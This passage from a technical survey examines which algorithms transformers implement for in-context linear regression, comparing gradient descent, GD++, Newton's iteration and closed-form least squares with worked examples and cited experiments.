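So the layer is nearly optimal only when noise would make any method inaccurate.

The second condition matters because the layer's matrix depends on N. Suppose the input variances are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. For test prompts of M examples, with M well below N, the layer's error is about √(N/M) times ridge's, apart from constants. A layer trained on prompts 16 times as long as the test prompts would have roughly four times the error of ridge.

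### What softmax attention changes

A single softmax head behaves like the kernel smoother described earlier. In the five-dimensional experiments of *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, it was less accurate than averaging. Two heads can be much more accurate.

These experiments used 40 examples per prompt. The noiseless outputs had a variance of 1, and the noise added to the labels had a variance of 0.1. From random starting values, every trained head developed the same structure. Its score for example i was ω(x_i·x_query) and its value was μy_i, so two numbers, ω and μ, described each head. They had the same sign in each head. In models with two or more heads, the active heads had ω's of nearly equal magnitude, and their μ's added up to about zero.

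In the two-head model, ω was about 0.13 in one head and −0.13 in the other, and μ was about 3.5 and −3.5. The positive head gives more weight to examples whose inputs point the same way as the query, and the negative head favors those that point the opposite way. For small ω, the softmax weight of example i in the positive head is approximately

(1/k)[1 + ω(x_i − x̄)·x_query],

where x̄ is the average input in the prompt. If ȳ is the average label and

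g = (1/k) Σ_i y_i (x_i − x̄)·x_query,

then the two heads contribute

μ(ȳ + ωg) and −μ(ȳ − ωg).

The average label cancels, and the sum is 2μωg. This has the form of an averaging prediction with the average input x̄ subtracted from every x_i. The paper calls it a debiased gradient step. In long prompts x̄ is close to 0, so the result is almost the same as ordinary averaging.

The trained weights closely match this account. Their multiplier 2μω is 2 × 3.50 × 0.127 ≈ 0.89, and the best multiplier according to the paper's theory is 1/(1 + 1.1 × 5/40) ≈ 0.88.

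A single head would predict poorly with such a small ω. To reach the same multiplier it would need μ ≈ 7, and its prediction would include 7ȳ with nothing to cancel it. The variance of ȳ is about 1.1/40, so this term would add an error of about 1.3, more than the error of always predicting zero. The trained single head has a larger ω ≈ 0.52 and a smaller μ ≈ 1.4, which shrinks the ȳ term, but at that ω the exponential is no longer close to a straight line.

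Adding more heads did not improve the predictions. In one four-head model, a positive head balanced two negative heads and the fourth had weights near zero, so the model made nearly the same predictions as a two-head model. With correlated inputs, the two heads still had opposite signs, but their key-query matrices were no longer multiples of the identity and instead corrected for the correlations.

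The exponential was not essential. It was replaced with other functions that are roughly 1 plus a multiple of the score when scores are small, and the weights were still divided by their sum. The trained models again had opposite heads, with multipliers between 0.88 and 1.01.

Dividing by the sum also helps on longer prompts. The paper's linear-attention model had a fixed factor of 1/40, so its estimate kept growing as examples were added. Its error rose beyond 40 examples, while that of the softmax models kept falling. This advantage comes from the normalization, so a linear layer that divides by the actual number of examples, like that of Zhang and colleagues, has it too. Neither layer adjusts its multiplier to the new length, so some error remains however long the prompt is.

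The paper describes the multi-head model's error as within a constant factor of the Bayes-optimal predictor's. At the paper's settings, the bound it proves for large problems gives a factor of about 2.1. But both errors include the noise in the query's label, which no method can predict. Measured against the noiseless answer, as elsewhere in these comparisons, the best gradient step has an error of about 0.14 and ridge about 0.014. Softmax heads reproduce the gradient step well and are no closer to ridge than the gradient step is.

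### When the average task is not zero

All of these results assume that the task weights w are centered on zero. In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) drew w from a Gaussian centered on a nonzero vector w_0. A model that has learned w_0 should predict w_0·x_query before it sees any examples. A plain linear-attention layer predicts 0 with no examples, because it has nothing to sum over and the query's label slot starts at 0.

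The best gradient step now starts from w_0 and predicts

w_0·x_query + (η/k) Σ_i (y_i − w_0·x_i)(x_i·x_query).

It only has to estimate the difference between w and w_0, so its error is the same as in the standard task, which is 0.34 with d = 20 and k = 40. If every coordinate of w_0 is 2, the average squared length of w is five times as large as in the standard task, and the best multiple of the averaging estimate has an error of 1.7.

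A linear layer can still take a gradient step from zero, but it no longer matches the best gradient step. Adding heads does not close the gap. Xie and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable loss does not improve beyond d + 1 heads, and a gap remained in their experiments.

They also state a theorem that, with unlimited examples, the gradient of the loss is never zero when w_0 is not zero, whatever the layer's weights. This is hard to reconcile with the consistency of averaging. With standard Gaussian inputs and a label slot that starts at 0, w_avg·x_query tends to the right answer for every w. The loss of an averaging layer therefore tends to zero, its lowest possible value, where the gradient must also be zero. So the gap matters for prompts of limited length and should disappear as they get longer.

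The proposed remedy is to fill the query's empty label slot with an initial guess that the model learns. Xie and colleagues show that a single head can again reproduce the best gradient step if this guess is w_0·x_query. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues already allowed this starting point, with w_0 in both the value matrix and the query's label slot. A full transformer may not need a special mechanism, since its feed-forward layers could supply the guess. Xie and colleagues cite related work in which a linear feed-forward layer combined with attention learned a nonzero starting point.

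### Gradient descent or a weighted average?

For one layer of linear attention on the standard task, "one step of gradient descent" and "a weighted sum of the labels" describe the same formula. The first description is more specific because it implies that the weights are proportional to x_i·x_query. Calling the formula "the averaging estimator" also implies this, without referring to an optimization algorithm.

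The results are also only weak evidence that training favors gradient descent over other methods, since the layer can compute little else. Mahankali and colleagues proved that the best layer still takes one gradient step for linear regression when the labels come from nonlinear neural networks with random weights. The same symmetries again rule out everything except a multiple of Σ_i y_i x_i.

With unequal covariance, the term "gradient step" becomes broader still, because any fixed matrix times w_avg counts as a preconditioned gradient step. Wu and colleagues call the same prediction a regularized Newton step, since Γ⁻¹ approximates the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. This step differs from Newton's iteration for inverting matrices.

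The gradient-descent description does add the prediction that applying the layer again should take a second step, if the layer replaces the examples' labels with the remaining errors. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by applying their trained layer up to 50 times. They multiplied each update by 0.75 because both the layer and gradient descent diverged without this scaling. The loss fell just as it did for gradient descent with the same scaling.

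Even this depends on how the prediction is read. Von Oswald and colleagues reverse the sign when they read it, so their layer subtracts its predictions from the labels. Zhang and colleagues read it directly, so their layer adds its predictions to the labels. In the two-dimensional example with η = 1, the labels 1 and 3 become −1 and −0.5 in the first design, but 3 and 6.5 in the second. Both layers make the same prediction for the query, but only the first leaves the errors used in a second gradient step. Training a single layer cannot favor either design, because the loss depends only on the query's prediction. In a model with several layers, the first layer's changes to the labels affect every later layer, so the two descriptions can be told apart.

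## Do deeper transformers take gradient steps or something faster?

Stacked linear-attention layers can take successive steps of gradient descent if each layer passes the remaining errors to the next. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that trained transformers learn in context this way, with each layer taking one step on the examples in the prompt. Fu and colleagues argue instead that the error shrinks much faster from layer to layer, at about the rate of Newton's iteration.

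### What one gradient step per layer could achieve

A gradient step of size c changes the estimate v to

v + c(w_avg − Sv).

Starting from zero with exact labels, gradient descent has error (I − cS)^t w after t steps. The eigenvectors of S are perpendicular directions along which the prompt's inputs are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue λ is the inputs' mean squared component along its direction. Each step multiplies the error along a direction by 1 − cλ. The step size c has to stay below 2/λ_max, or the error along the direction with the largest λ will grow. The error therefore shrinks slowly along directions with small λ, and the number of steps needed is roughly proportional to the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest λ to the smallest.

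In the two-dimensional example, the λ's are about 1.31 and 0.19, so κ is about 7. With step size 1, the first four estimates are

(2, 1.5), (1.25, 1.25), (1.375, 1.5), (1.25, 1.5625).

The true weights are (1, 2). Each step multiplies the error along the slow direction by 0.81, so about a fifth of it remains after eight steps.

A network can learn a different step size for each layer, which helps, but only so much. When k = d and both are large, the eigenvalues of S follow a known distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. With the best possible step sizes fixed in advance, the lowest normalized error after L steps is then

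1/(L + 1).

The predicted error is 0.5 after one gradient step, close to the 0.51 of rescaled averaging with 20 examples in 20 dimensions, and about 0.08 after 12 steps. The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.02 with the same number of examples. Plain gradient descent would need about 50 steps to reach that error, so the transformer's layers cannot each be taking one such step.

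### GD++: changing the inputs as well as the labels

Von Oswald and colleagues also found that their linear-attention models with several layers generally did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. A modified version of gradient descent, which they call GD++, matched the models much more closely.

In GD++, each layer also replaces every input x_j, including the query, with

(I − γS)x_j,

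where γ is a number that training sets. A single attention head can do this together with the gradient step if its value matrix keeps the input as well as the label. The change shrinks the inputs most along the directions where they are most spread out. Each λ becomes λ(1 − γλ)², so a good choice of γ brings the λ's closer together and makes the next gradient step more effective.

In the two-dimensional example, γ = 0.5 lets two steps reach the correct prediction of −1. It turns the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) into (0.5, −0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), which are perpendicular and equally long, so both λ's become 0.156. It also turns the query (1, −1) into (0.75, −1). The first gradient step predicts 0.5 for the query and changes the labels from 1 and 3 to −1 and −0.5. A second step of size 1/0.156 = 6.4 on the new inputs and labels adds −1.5, which brings the prediction to −1. Two plain steps of size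 1 would predict 0.

One value of γ can always equalize two λ's but not 20. A trained layer must also use the same γ for every prompt, so GD++ needs more than two layers on realistic tasks.

Von Oswald and colleagues compared GD++ with several trained models:

- A looped model, which applied one layer twice, matched two steps of GD++ in its loss and predictions. A model with weights halfway between the trained weights and the GD++ construction also performed well.
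- A model with five separate layers matched GD++ once the researchers tuned a step size and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. Its loss was close to zero. Here, though, averaging the trained and constructed weights usually raised the loss.
- A 12-layer model with feed-forward layers and four linear-attention heads per layer closely resembled 12 steps of GD++.

The looped and five-layer models resembled plain gradient descent early in training and GD++ later. The evidence is strongest for the looped model, because both its weights and its predictions match. For the 12-layer model, the evidence is that it behaves similarly. The match with gradient-based methods was generally weaker in smaller models that used softmax or layer normalization (which rescales each position's vector).

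### Preconditioned steps and looped transformers

Preconditioning every step can also improve on plain gradient descent. With a fixed matrix A, each step changes the estimate from v to v + A(w_avg − Sv), and the error after t steps is (I − AS)^t w.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* that stacked linear-attention layers can take such steps by storing A in the matrix that computes the attention scores. They also analyzed the best two-layer model among those whose weights follow a certain sparse pattern. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe this model in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* as gradient descent with an adaptive step size, and note that the best multi-layer model without such restrictions was still unknown.

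In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) analyzed a looped linear transformer, which applies one layer L times. They proved that the model with the lowest loss takes L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioner A close to the inverse of the input covariance matrix Λ. They also proved that when Λ = I, training gets close to this solution from suitable starting values.

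These results do not show that training prefers gradient descent to GD++, because Gatmiry and colleagues fix at zero the weights that their model would need to change the inputs and learn GD++. The theorem about the best model also requires extremely long prompts, about ten billion examples for d = 20 and two loops. With that many examples, S is almost equal to Λ, so a single preconditioned step already gives nearly the right answer. On the standard task Λ is the identity, so choosing A close to Λ⁻¹ only sets a step size.

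Repeating the same step can also change the best A in unexpected ways. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) studied a two-layer linear transformer with shared weights on two-dimensional tasks. The best A only rescales the gradient when there are fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates the gradient when there are 15 or more.

A model can also repeat a layer by reading its own output. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) considers a one-layer model that outputs an estimate of w. The best it can do in a single pass is again the rescaled averaging estimator, but the same layer can take many gradient steps if the model can write intermediate estimates and read them back.

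### Newton's iteration and its link to gradient descent

Newton's iteration estimates the inverse of S instead of improving the weights directly. It starts from a guess M and repeatedly computes

M_new = 2M − M S M.

At any point, the estimated weights are M w_avg. Once MS is close to the identity, each iteration squares the remaining error, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001.

The iteration looks very different from gradient descent, but if it starts from M = cI, then t iterations give exactly the same weights as 2^t gradient steps of size c. To prove this, write the estimate after n gradient steps from zero as N_n w_avg, where

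N_n = c[I + (I − cS) + (I − cS)² + ... + (I − cS)^(n−1)].

Multiplying this sum by S gives S N_n = I − (I − cS)^n. Applying one Newton iteration to N_n therefore gives

2N_n − N_n S N_n = N_n(2I − S N_n) = N_n[I + (I − cS)^n] = N_2n.

The last equality holds because multiplying the n terms of the sum by (I − cS)^n produces the next n terms, so each Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient steps. The starting guess cI is N_1, so t iterations give N_n with n = 2^t. The proof does not use the inverse of S, so the result also holds for noisy labels and for prompts with fewer examples than dimensions.

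In the two-dimensional example with c = 1, Newton's iteration starts at (2, 1.5), moves to (1.25, 1.25) and then to (1.25, 1.5625). These are gradient descent's first, second and fourth estimates. The next iteration gives the eighth, (1.11, 1.82).

Because Newton's iteration and gradient descent pass through the same sequence of estimates, a network's predictions at a single layer cannot show which method it uses. The disagreement is about how far each layer moves along that sequence.

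### How Fu and colleagues compared the layers

Fu and colleagues trained the same kind of 12-layer softmax transformer as Garg and colleagues, with d = 20 and up to 40 examples. They then froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each layer to measure how well that layer's vectors could already predict the answer. For each layer, they looked for the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps whose errors were most similar to the layer's. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of errors, each with one error per prompt length.

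The transformer's predictions improved from layer to layer. The best-matching number of Newton iterations rose by roughly three per layer, from 2 at layer 3 to 5 at layer 4, 8 at layer 5 and about 20 at layer 9. After layer 9, both the transformer and Newton's iteration were close to the least-squares solution, so there was little left to compare. Matching by implied weights gave a similar pattern. For gradient descent, the best match was about 200 steps at layer 7 and at least 900 at layer 9.

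From layer 7 to layer 9, the measured number of gradient steps comes closer to doubling per layer than to growing by the factor of 2³ = 8 that three Newton iterations from M = cI would give. The difference arises because Fu and colleagues start Newton's iteration from M = αS instead. By the same proof, t iterations then equal 2^t gradient steps that each multiply the gradient by αS. The slow directions converge even more slowly, because λ² replaces λ in the convergence rate. These directions need about twice as many iterations as they would from M = cI, so three iterations per layer from αS correspond to about one and a half from cI, or nearly a tripling of gradient steps.

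The figure of three iterations per layer depends on the starting point, but the finding that progress grows by a constant factor per layer holds regardless of the starting point. That finding rules out one gradient step per layer.

### Other methods that fit the layers

Fu and colleagues conclude that transformers approximate some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. They do not claim that this method is Newton's iteration in particular. For BFGS, which estimates the loss's second derivatives from successive gradients, the number of matching steps also rose by a steady amount per layer from layer 6 to layer 11.

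They also tested conjugate gradient, which chooses each new direction to avoid undoing the progress of earlier steps. They count it as slower than the transformer because the number of matching steps grows faster than the number of layers. But if we compare each layer with the best-matching number of steps, conjugate gradient fits slightly better than Newton's iteration at most layers. At layer 6, for example, its similarity is 0.957, compared with 0.954 for Newton's iteration. The case for Newton's iteration therefore rests on the regular increase in matching iterations from layer to layer.

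The conjugate-gradient counts roughly double per layer, from 1, 2, 4 and 7 at layers 3 to 6 to about 14 at layer 7. After t steps, conjugate gradient has found the best fit to the examples among all estimates of the form p(S)w_avg, where p is a polynomial of degree t − 1. The transformer therefore progresses about as fast as it would if each layer doubled the degree of the polynomial it could use.

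### Inputs with very unequal spread

In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues compared the rival methods on ill-conditioned inputs, where the methods differ most. The inputs had variance 100 along ten directions and variance 1 along the other ten, which gives their covariance matrix a condition number of 100. They chose the directions at random for each prompt, so no fixed preconditioning matrix could correct for the uneven variance.

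The transformer still did well, matching about 21 Newton iterations, the same number as at the last layers on ordinary prompts. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, so a model that took one gradient step per layer would need about that many layers. Even a preconditioned version would need many more than 12 layers, since it could not store the right matrix.

The starting point is again the reason the two counts seem not to fit the identity above, which would equate 21 iterations with 2²¹, or about two million, gradient steps. From M = cI, 11 iterations would equal 2,048 gradient steps. Starting from αS roughly doubles the number of iterations, to about 21 or 22.

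This result is strong evidence against gradient descent, whether plain or with any fixed preconditioner, but not against GD++, which uses the prompt to compute its changes to the inputs.

### How stacked attention gets ahead of gradient descent

Linear attention can improve this quickly because each layer multiplies three copies of its input. The score is a product of two vectors, and the layer multiplies it by a third. The first layer's output can therefore contain third powers of the original inputs, the second layer's can contain ninth powers, and after L layers the powers can reach 3^L. After L plain gradient steps, the estimate is w_avg multiplied by a polynomial in S of degree only L − 1.

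Giannou and colleagues make the comparison for a network that receives the matrix itself. Two layers can reach its ninth power, while two Newton iterations reach the seventh. Two iterations of a third-order version of Newton's method, which cubes the error instead of squaring it, reach the seventeenth. They then trained linear-attention models with one to six layers on ten-dimensional tasks with 50 examples. On queries within the training range, each model's predictions lay between those of second- and third-order Newton run for as many steps as the model had layers. Beyond four layers, the models barely improved, which Giannou and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training. On queries far outside the training range, the models did not follow the linear function at all.

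A high power alone does not make a method accurate, because the network also has to find the right coefficients. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved that GD++ can do this. With suitable settings, it comes within a relative error ε of the least-squares prediction in a number of layers proportional to

log κ + log log(1/ε).

Newton's iteration has the same rate. Plain gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε).

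A simple choice of γ shows where the two terms come from. Let each layer use γ = 1/(3λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue at that layer. If a direction's λ is a fraction r of λ_max, then after the layer that fraction becomes

(9/4) r (1 − r/3)².

Small fractions grow by a factor of about 2.25 per layer, so the number of layers needed at first is proportional to log κ. Starting from r = 0.01, which corresponds to a condition number of 100, the fractions after successive layers are 0.022, 0.050, 0.11, 0.23, 0.43, 0.71, 0.93 and 0.997. When a fraction is close to 1, each layer roughly squares the remaining gap, which gives the log log term. Once all the fractions are close to 1, the inputs are equally spread in every direction and a single gradient step gives nearly the exact answer.

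λ_max changes from prompt to prompt, while γ is fixed after training. Training can set γ to suit the largest λ_max likely to occur, but this slows progress on other prompts.

### Linear transformers that go beyond GD++

Vladymyrov and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a linear transformer's prediction for the query is always a weight vector multiplied by the query, regardless of the number of layers or their weights. Each layer updates this weight vector. If the attention matrices are diagonal, the updates resemble gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

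When every prompt has the same noise level, training leads to GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues drew a different noise level for each prompt, so the best ridge penalty also varied. GD++ did poorly on this task because it behaved as if all prompts had the same noise. Trained linear transformers did much better, even when limited to diagonal matrices.

Each layer of such a diagonal model has four parameters, which control how much the inputs and the labels each affect the next layer's inputs and labels. GD++ uses two of them. One of the others lets the model shrink the labels according to the sum of their squares. Noisier prompts tend to have larger labels, so this can imitate the stronger shrinkage that ridge regression applies to noisy data. These models still take something like gradient steps, but the algorithm as a whole is neither gradient descent nor Newton's iteration.

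### Can a transformer run Newton's iteration?

Fu and colleagues proved that it can, by constructing the weights. It may seem that the network would need to store the d × d matrix M at one position, but the construction spreads it over the prompt. The position of example j holds only x_j and Mx_j, which takes 2d numbers. One Newton iteration changes Mx_j to

2Mx_j − M S M x_j.

The last term is an average over the examples, (1/k) Σ_i (x_i·Mx_j) Mx_i, which has the form of a linear-attention output, so one layer can run one iteration. The construction takes three more layers to set up the starting matrix and five to produce the prediction, so it needs t + 8 layers for t iterations. The construction by Giannou and colleagues needs t + 3 layers, and an earlier one needed 13 layers per iteration.

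These constructions are much slower than the trained network. With 12 layers, the first can run at most 4 iterations and the second 9, but the last layers of the trained transformer match about 21 iterations. All three counts are for iterations that start from a multiple of S, so they are comparable. The constructions prove that transformers can reach Newton's rate of convergence, but the trained model must be doing something else.

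### What a causal mask changes

Another problem is that the constructions for gradient descent, GD++ and Newton's iteration let each example's position attend to the whole prompt. But the GPT-2-style models of Garg and Fu and their colleagues have a causal mask, which hides later positions.

Suppose a network with this mask takes one gradient step per layer. The first layer's prediction for the query is the same as before, because the query comes last and can attend to every example. But the error left at example 1 now reflects a step based on that example alone, and the error at example 2 reflects a step based on examples 1 and 2. The next layer then combines errors from different weight estimates.

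We can work out where this process ends. Let w_j be the weight estimate at example j after many layers. It is a sum of the first j inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient a_i that every layer adjusts in proportion to the error y_i − w_i·x_i. With small enough steps, the process stops when all these errors are zero. Since w_i = w_{i−1} + a_i x_i, this requires

w_i = w_{i−1} + (y_i − w_{i−1}·x_i) x_i/‖x_i‖².

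This is online gradient descent, the method that the LSTM resembled. In the two-dimensional example, it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The final estimate fits the second example but predicts 2 for the first, whose label is 1. More layers would not help because the process has already converged.

On the standard task in d dimensions, each update of online gradient descent removes on average 1/d of the squared error in the weights, so the normalized error after k examples is (1 − 1/d)^k. In 20 dimensions this is 0.36 with 20 examples and 0.13 with 40, while the trained transformer's errors are 0.02 and 0.0006. Fu and colleagues also found an error similarity of 0.81 between the transformer and online gradient descent, compared with 0.99 between the transformer and Newton's iteration.

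The trained model therefore avoids the problem somehow. The mask does not prevent this, since the query's position can read every example in every layer. But a causally masked network cannot implement the constructions as published, and how it organizes the computation instead cannot be inferred from similar convergence rates.

### What remains in dispute

The best reply from the gradient-descent side is that GD++ accounts for the fast convergence, since it reaches Newton's rate using gradient steps and a simple change to the inputs. The weights of looped linear models also provide direct evidence for GD++, whereas the evidence of Fu and colleagues comes from predictions. Vladymyrov and colleagues suggest that their theorem could plausibly explain why transformers looked like Newton's iteration.

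Fu and colleagues cite the same theorem to support their own view. They argue that a method that reaches Newton's rate by correcting for the curvature of the loss is second-order, even if each layer contains a gradient step. They also note that, by known lower bounds, methods using only gradients cannot in general converge this fast.

Both sides thus accept that GD++ is fast and disagree mainly about what to call it. Neither has shown that a 12-layer softmax transformer with a causal mask runs GD++, Newton's iteration or any other specific method. The detailed matches in the weights come from small linear-attention models without a mask, and the layer-by-layer comparisons with the larger model identify only its rate of progress.

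Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". For classification, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) favors gradient descent with normalized steps, but that task has a different loss and no closed-form solution.

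*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) includes a small direct test on a task with one input coordinate, where the transformer must estimate a slope and an intercept. The trained transformer's average squared error was 0.000058, comparable to the error after four steps of gradient descent on the slope with a step size of 0.5. The network seems too simple to run four steps, which again suggests that it makes more progress per layer than one gradient step.

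A task with a single slope can hardly distinguish gradient steps from a faster method. There is only one λ, so the condition number is 1, and a single gradient step of size 1/λ would give the exact answer. The number of steps that matches the transformer therefore depends mostly on the chosen step size. A more informative test would use inputs with many dimensions and unequal spread across them, as Fu and colleagues did, and would compare the layers with GD++ as well as with plain gradient descent.

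## Can a transformer compute the closed-form solution, and do trained ones do so?

The methods in the previous section approach the least-squares solution in steps. A closed-form method would compute it directly from the formula ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Unlike averaging, this requires dividing by a number that depends on the inputs in the prompt.

With one input coordinate and no intercept, averaging and least squares estimate w as

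(1/k) Σ_i x_i y_i and (Σ_i x_i y_i)/(Σ_i x_i²).

Averaging divides by the number of examples, which is fixed for a given prompt length. With one coordinate, least squares divides by Σ_i x_i², which changes from prompt to prompt. With two coordinates, if S has rows (a, b) and (b, c), its inverse has rows (c, −b) and (−b, a), all divided by ac − b².

The output of linear attention is a polynomial in the numbers in the prompt, and no polynomial equals 1/s for every s. Gradient descent and Newton's iteration use polynomials that approximate 1/s over a limited range. A transformer has to use some other part of its architecture to divide exactly.

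### Updating the inverse one example at a time

Akyürek and colleagues showed how a transformer could compute the closed-form solution for ridge regression. Their construction uses the Sherman–Morrison formula to update a known inverse each time an example is added, so it never has to invert a whole matrix at once.

Let A be λI plus the sum of x_j x_jᵀ over the examples so far, let x be the next input, and let u = A⁻¹x. The formula is

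(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − uuᵀ/(1 + x·u).

Multiplying the right-hand side by A + xxᵀ confirms the formula, since the product is I + xuᵀ − (1 + x·u)xuᵀ/(1 + x·u), which equals I. The only division is by the single number 1 + x·u, which is at least 1. Before the first example, A is λI and its inverse is I/λ.

In the two-dimensional example with λ = 1, the inverse starts as the identity. The first input, (1, 0), gives u = (1, 0) and a divisor of 2, so the rows of the inverse become (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). The second input, (1, 1), gives u = (0.5, 1) and a divisor of 2.5, so the rows become (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6). Multiplying this matrix by Xᵀy = (4, 3) gives the ridge estimate (1, 1). With λ = 0.01, the same steps give (1.01, 1.97), close to the true weights (1, 2).

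The update can also act on the weights directly:

w_new = w_old + (y − w_old·x)(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹x.

This recursion resembles online gradient descent, with the inverse matrix in place of the step size, so *MesaNet* (2025) describes a network layer based on it as an online Newton method. The recursion processes one example at a time, like an iterative method, but its estimate after each example is exactly the ridge solution.

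### How layer normalization can divide

Layer normalization takes the numbers at one position, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Networks normally include it to stabilize training, but Akyürek and colleagues use it to divide one number by another.

Suppose a position has four slots and the network needs to compute 5/2.5. It fills the slots with

(2500, 5, −2505, 0).

The mean is 0. The two large entries dominate the standard deviation, which is about 1,770, or roughly 707 times 2.5. Layer normalization divides the 5 by the standard deviation, and a fixed weight then multiplies the result by 707, which gives 1.998. Larger constants make the answer more accurate, within the limits of numerical precision.

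The construction also has to multiply numbers held at the same position, and it uses the feed-forward network for this. GeLU, the activation function there, is slightly curved near zero, so for small a and b

GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b) ≈ 0.8ab.

Dividing by 0.8 gives the product.

### Why trained models cannot be using this construction

Akyürek and colleagues list 13 operations for processing one example, each of which takes one layer. The network repeats them for every further example, so a prompt of 40 examples would need 520 layers. Some operations could share a layer, but the update for each example depends on the inverse computed for the previous one, so the examples must be processed in order. Even at one layer per example, the network would need 40 layers, whereas the main trained model in the same paper has 16.

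The construction also stores d × d matrices at a single position. According to the paper's list, this takes 3d² + 5d + 3 numbers, or 235 for d = 8 and 851 for d = 16, not counting working space. The trained models gave ridge-like predictions with widths of only 16 for d = 8 and 32 for d = 16. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that trained models use the available space more efficiently than their construction does.

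A network this narrow may still be able to invert a matrix, because it can spread the matrix over many positions, as the constructions for Newton's iteration do.

Some researchers have instead built the least-squares solution into the architecture. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) introduces the mesa-layer, an attention layer that uses the Sherman–Morrison recursion to solve a regularized least-squares problem at every position. This recursion scaled poorly, according to *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models* (2026), and the later MesaNet solves the same equations with conjugate gradient. An iterative method may therefore be more practical even in a layer designed to output the exact solution.

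### Ridge regression without division

Bai and colleagues proved that a transformer can output the ridge or least-squares prediction to any desired accuracy. In the proof, each attention layer takes one gradient step, and a final layer reads out the prediction. The network never inverts a matrix, although the theorem is sometimes read as a result about the closed form.

The number of layers is about

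2κ log(1/δ) + 1,

where δ is the allowed error as a share of the largest prediction the theorem permits. For least squares, κ is the condition number of S. The ridge penalty adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, which lowers κ. In large problems with twice as many examples as dimensions and no penalty, κ is about 34, so an error of 1% takes about 310 layers. Each layer needs at most three heads, and the width is proportional to d instead of d². Bai and colleagues also give an explicit bound on the error, which the Sherman–Morrison construction lacks.

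The two constructions can thus give nearly identical predictions by different procedures. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) uses the term "functional equivalence" for programs that give the same output for every input. It calls this the weakest sense in which two algorithms can be the same, since every algorithm has infinitely many functional equivalents.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an exact example of two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have the same probabilities at a certain delay. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. But in the four-unit network, leaving one unit unrecorded allows different mechanisms to produce identical data.

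### Regression with one input variable

The most direct search for a closed form in trained models comes from two 2026 papers by Katsuyuki Hagiwara, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (July) and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (November). Each task has one input variable, a slope and an intercept. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average input and label in the prompt, V the variance of the inputs and C their covariance with the labels. The least-squares prediction for a query u is

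ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄).

For example, the inputs 0 and 4 with labels 1 and 9 give x̄ = 2, ȳ = 5, V = 4 and C = 8. The slope is 8/4 = 2, and the prediction for u = 3 is 7. Without the division by V, the slope would be 8.

Hagiwara constructed a network that computes this formula with two layers, two heads and only four numbers per position:

1. The first layer computes x̄ and ȳ and subtracts them from every position. The query's label slot started at 0, so it now holds −ȳ.
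2. In the second layer, one head multiplies C by each input's deviation from x̄. The other head puts V and −V in two other slots, so that layer normalization divides by V.
3. Adding the result to the label slot leaves the least-squares prediction with its sign reversed, and an output weight of the opposite sign corrects this.

In the July version, the query's own input and empty label enter the averages, so the construction is accurate only for long prompts. The November version uses a mask to leave the query out of these sums.

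Hagiwara then trained networks of this size on prompts with 50 examples, using the least-squares prediction as the target instead of the true label. Many settings of the weights give the same output, which makes trained weights hard to interpret. Hagiwara therefore added an l1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values as in Lasso, to push unneeded weights to zero. The penalty covered the input and output weights in July and only the output weights in November.

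To find out whether the networks divide by V, Hagiwara measured the correlation across prompts between 1/V and the reciprocal of the standard deviation used by the last layer normalization. In each paper, it exceeded 0.9 in two of ten training runs. Accuracy did not depend on it:

- In July, the most accurate run had a correlation of 0.51.
- In November, the most accurate run had a correlation of 0.97. But two runs with correlations of 0.35 and 0.46 were more accurate than the run with the highest correlation, 0.99.

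Networks of the same size therefore seem to have more than one way to approximate least squares.

A high correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. With 50 standard Gaussian inputs, V is usually between 0.6 and 1.4. Over this narrow range, 1/V and 1/√V have a correlation above 0.99, so a network that divided by √V would also produce a high correlation.

For the most accurate November run, Hagiwara fitted the network's output to a list of candidate terms. The coefficients of ȳ, (C/V)u and (C/V)x̄ were 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003, and all others were below 0.02 in size. The fit confirms that the network computes the least-squares function, which was its training target, but does not show how.

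The internal evidence is more mixed. As in the construction, the query's position supplies almost all of the slope. But its output also contains terms absent from the formula, such as 0.72ȳ/V. The outputs at the other positions cancel these terms. Hagiwara attributes this difference to the many equivalent ways of setting the weights.

### Could these small networks be using gradient descent?

Hagiwara argues that the networks are too small for this. Even with the best step size, one gradient step on the slope leaves an average squared error of 0.043. Matching the November network would take four steps, and these don't fit in two layers because even two steps take three layers in Hagiwara's construction.

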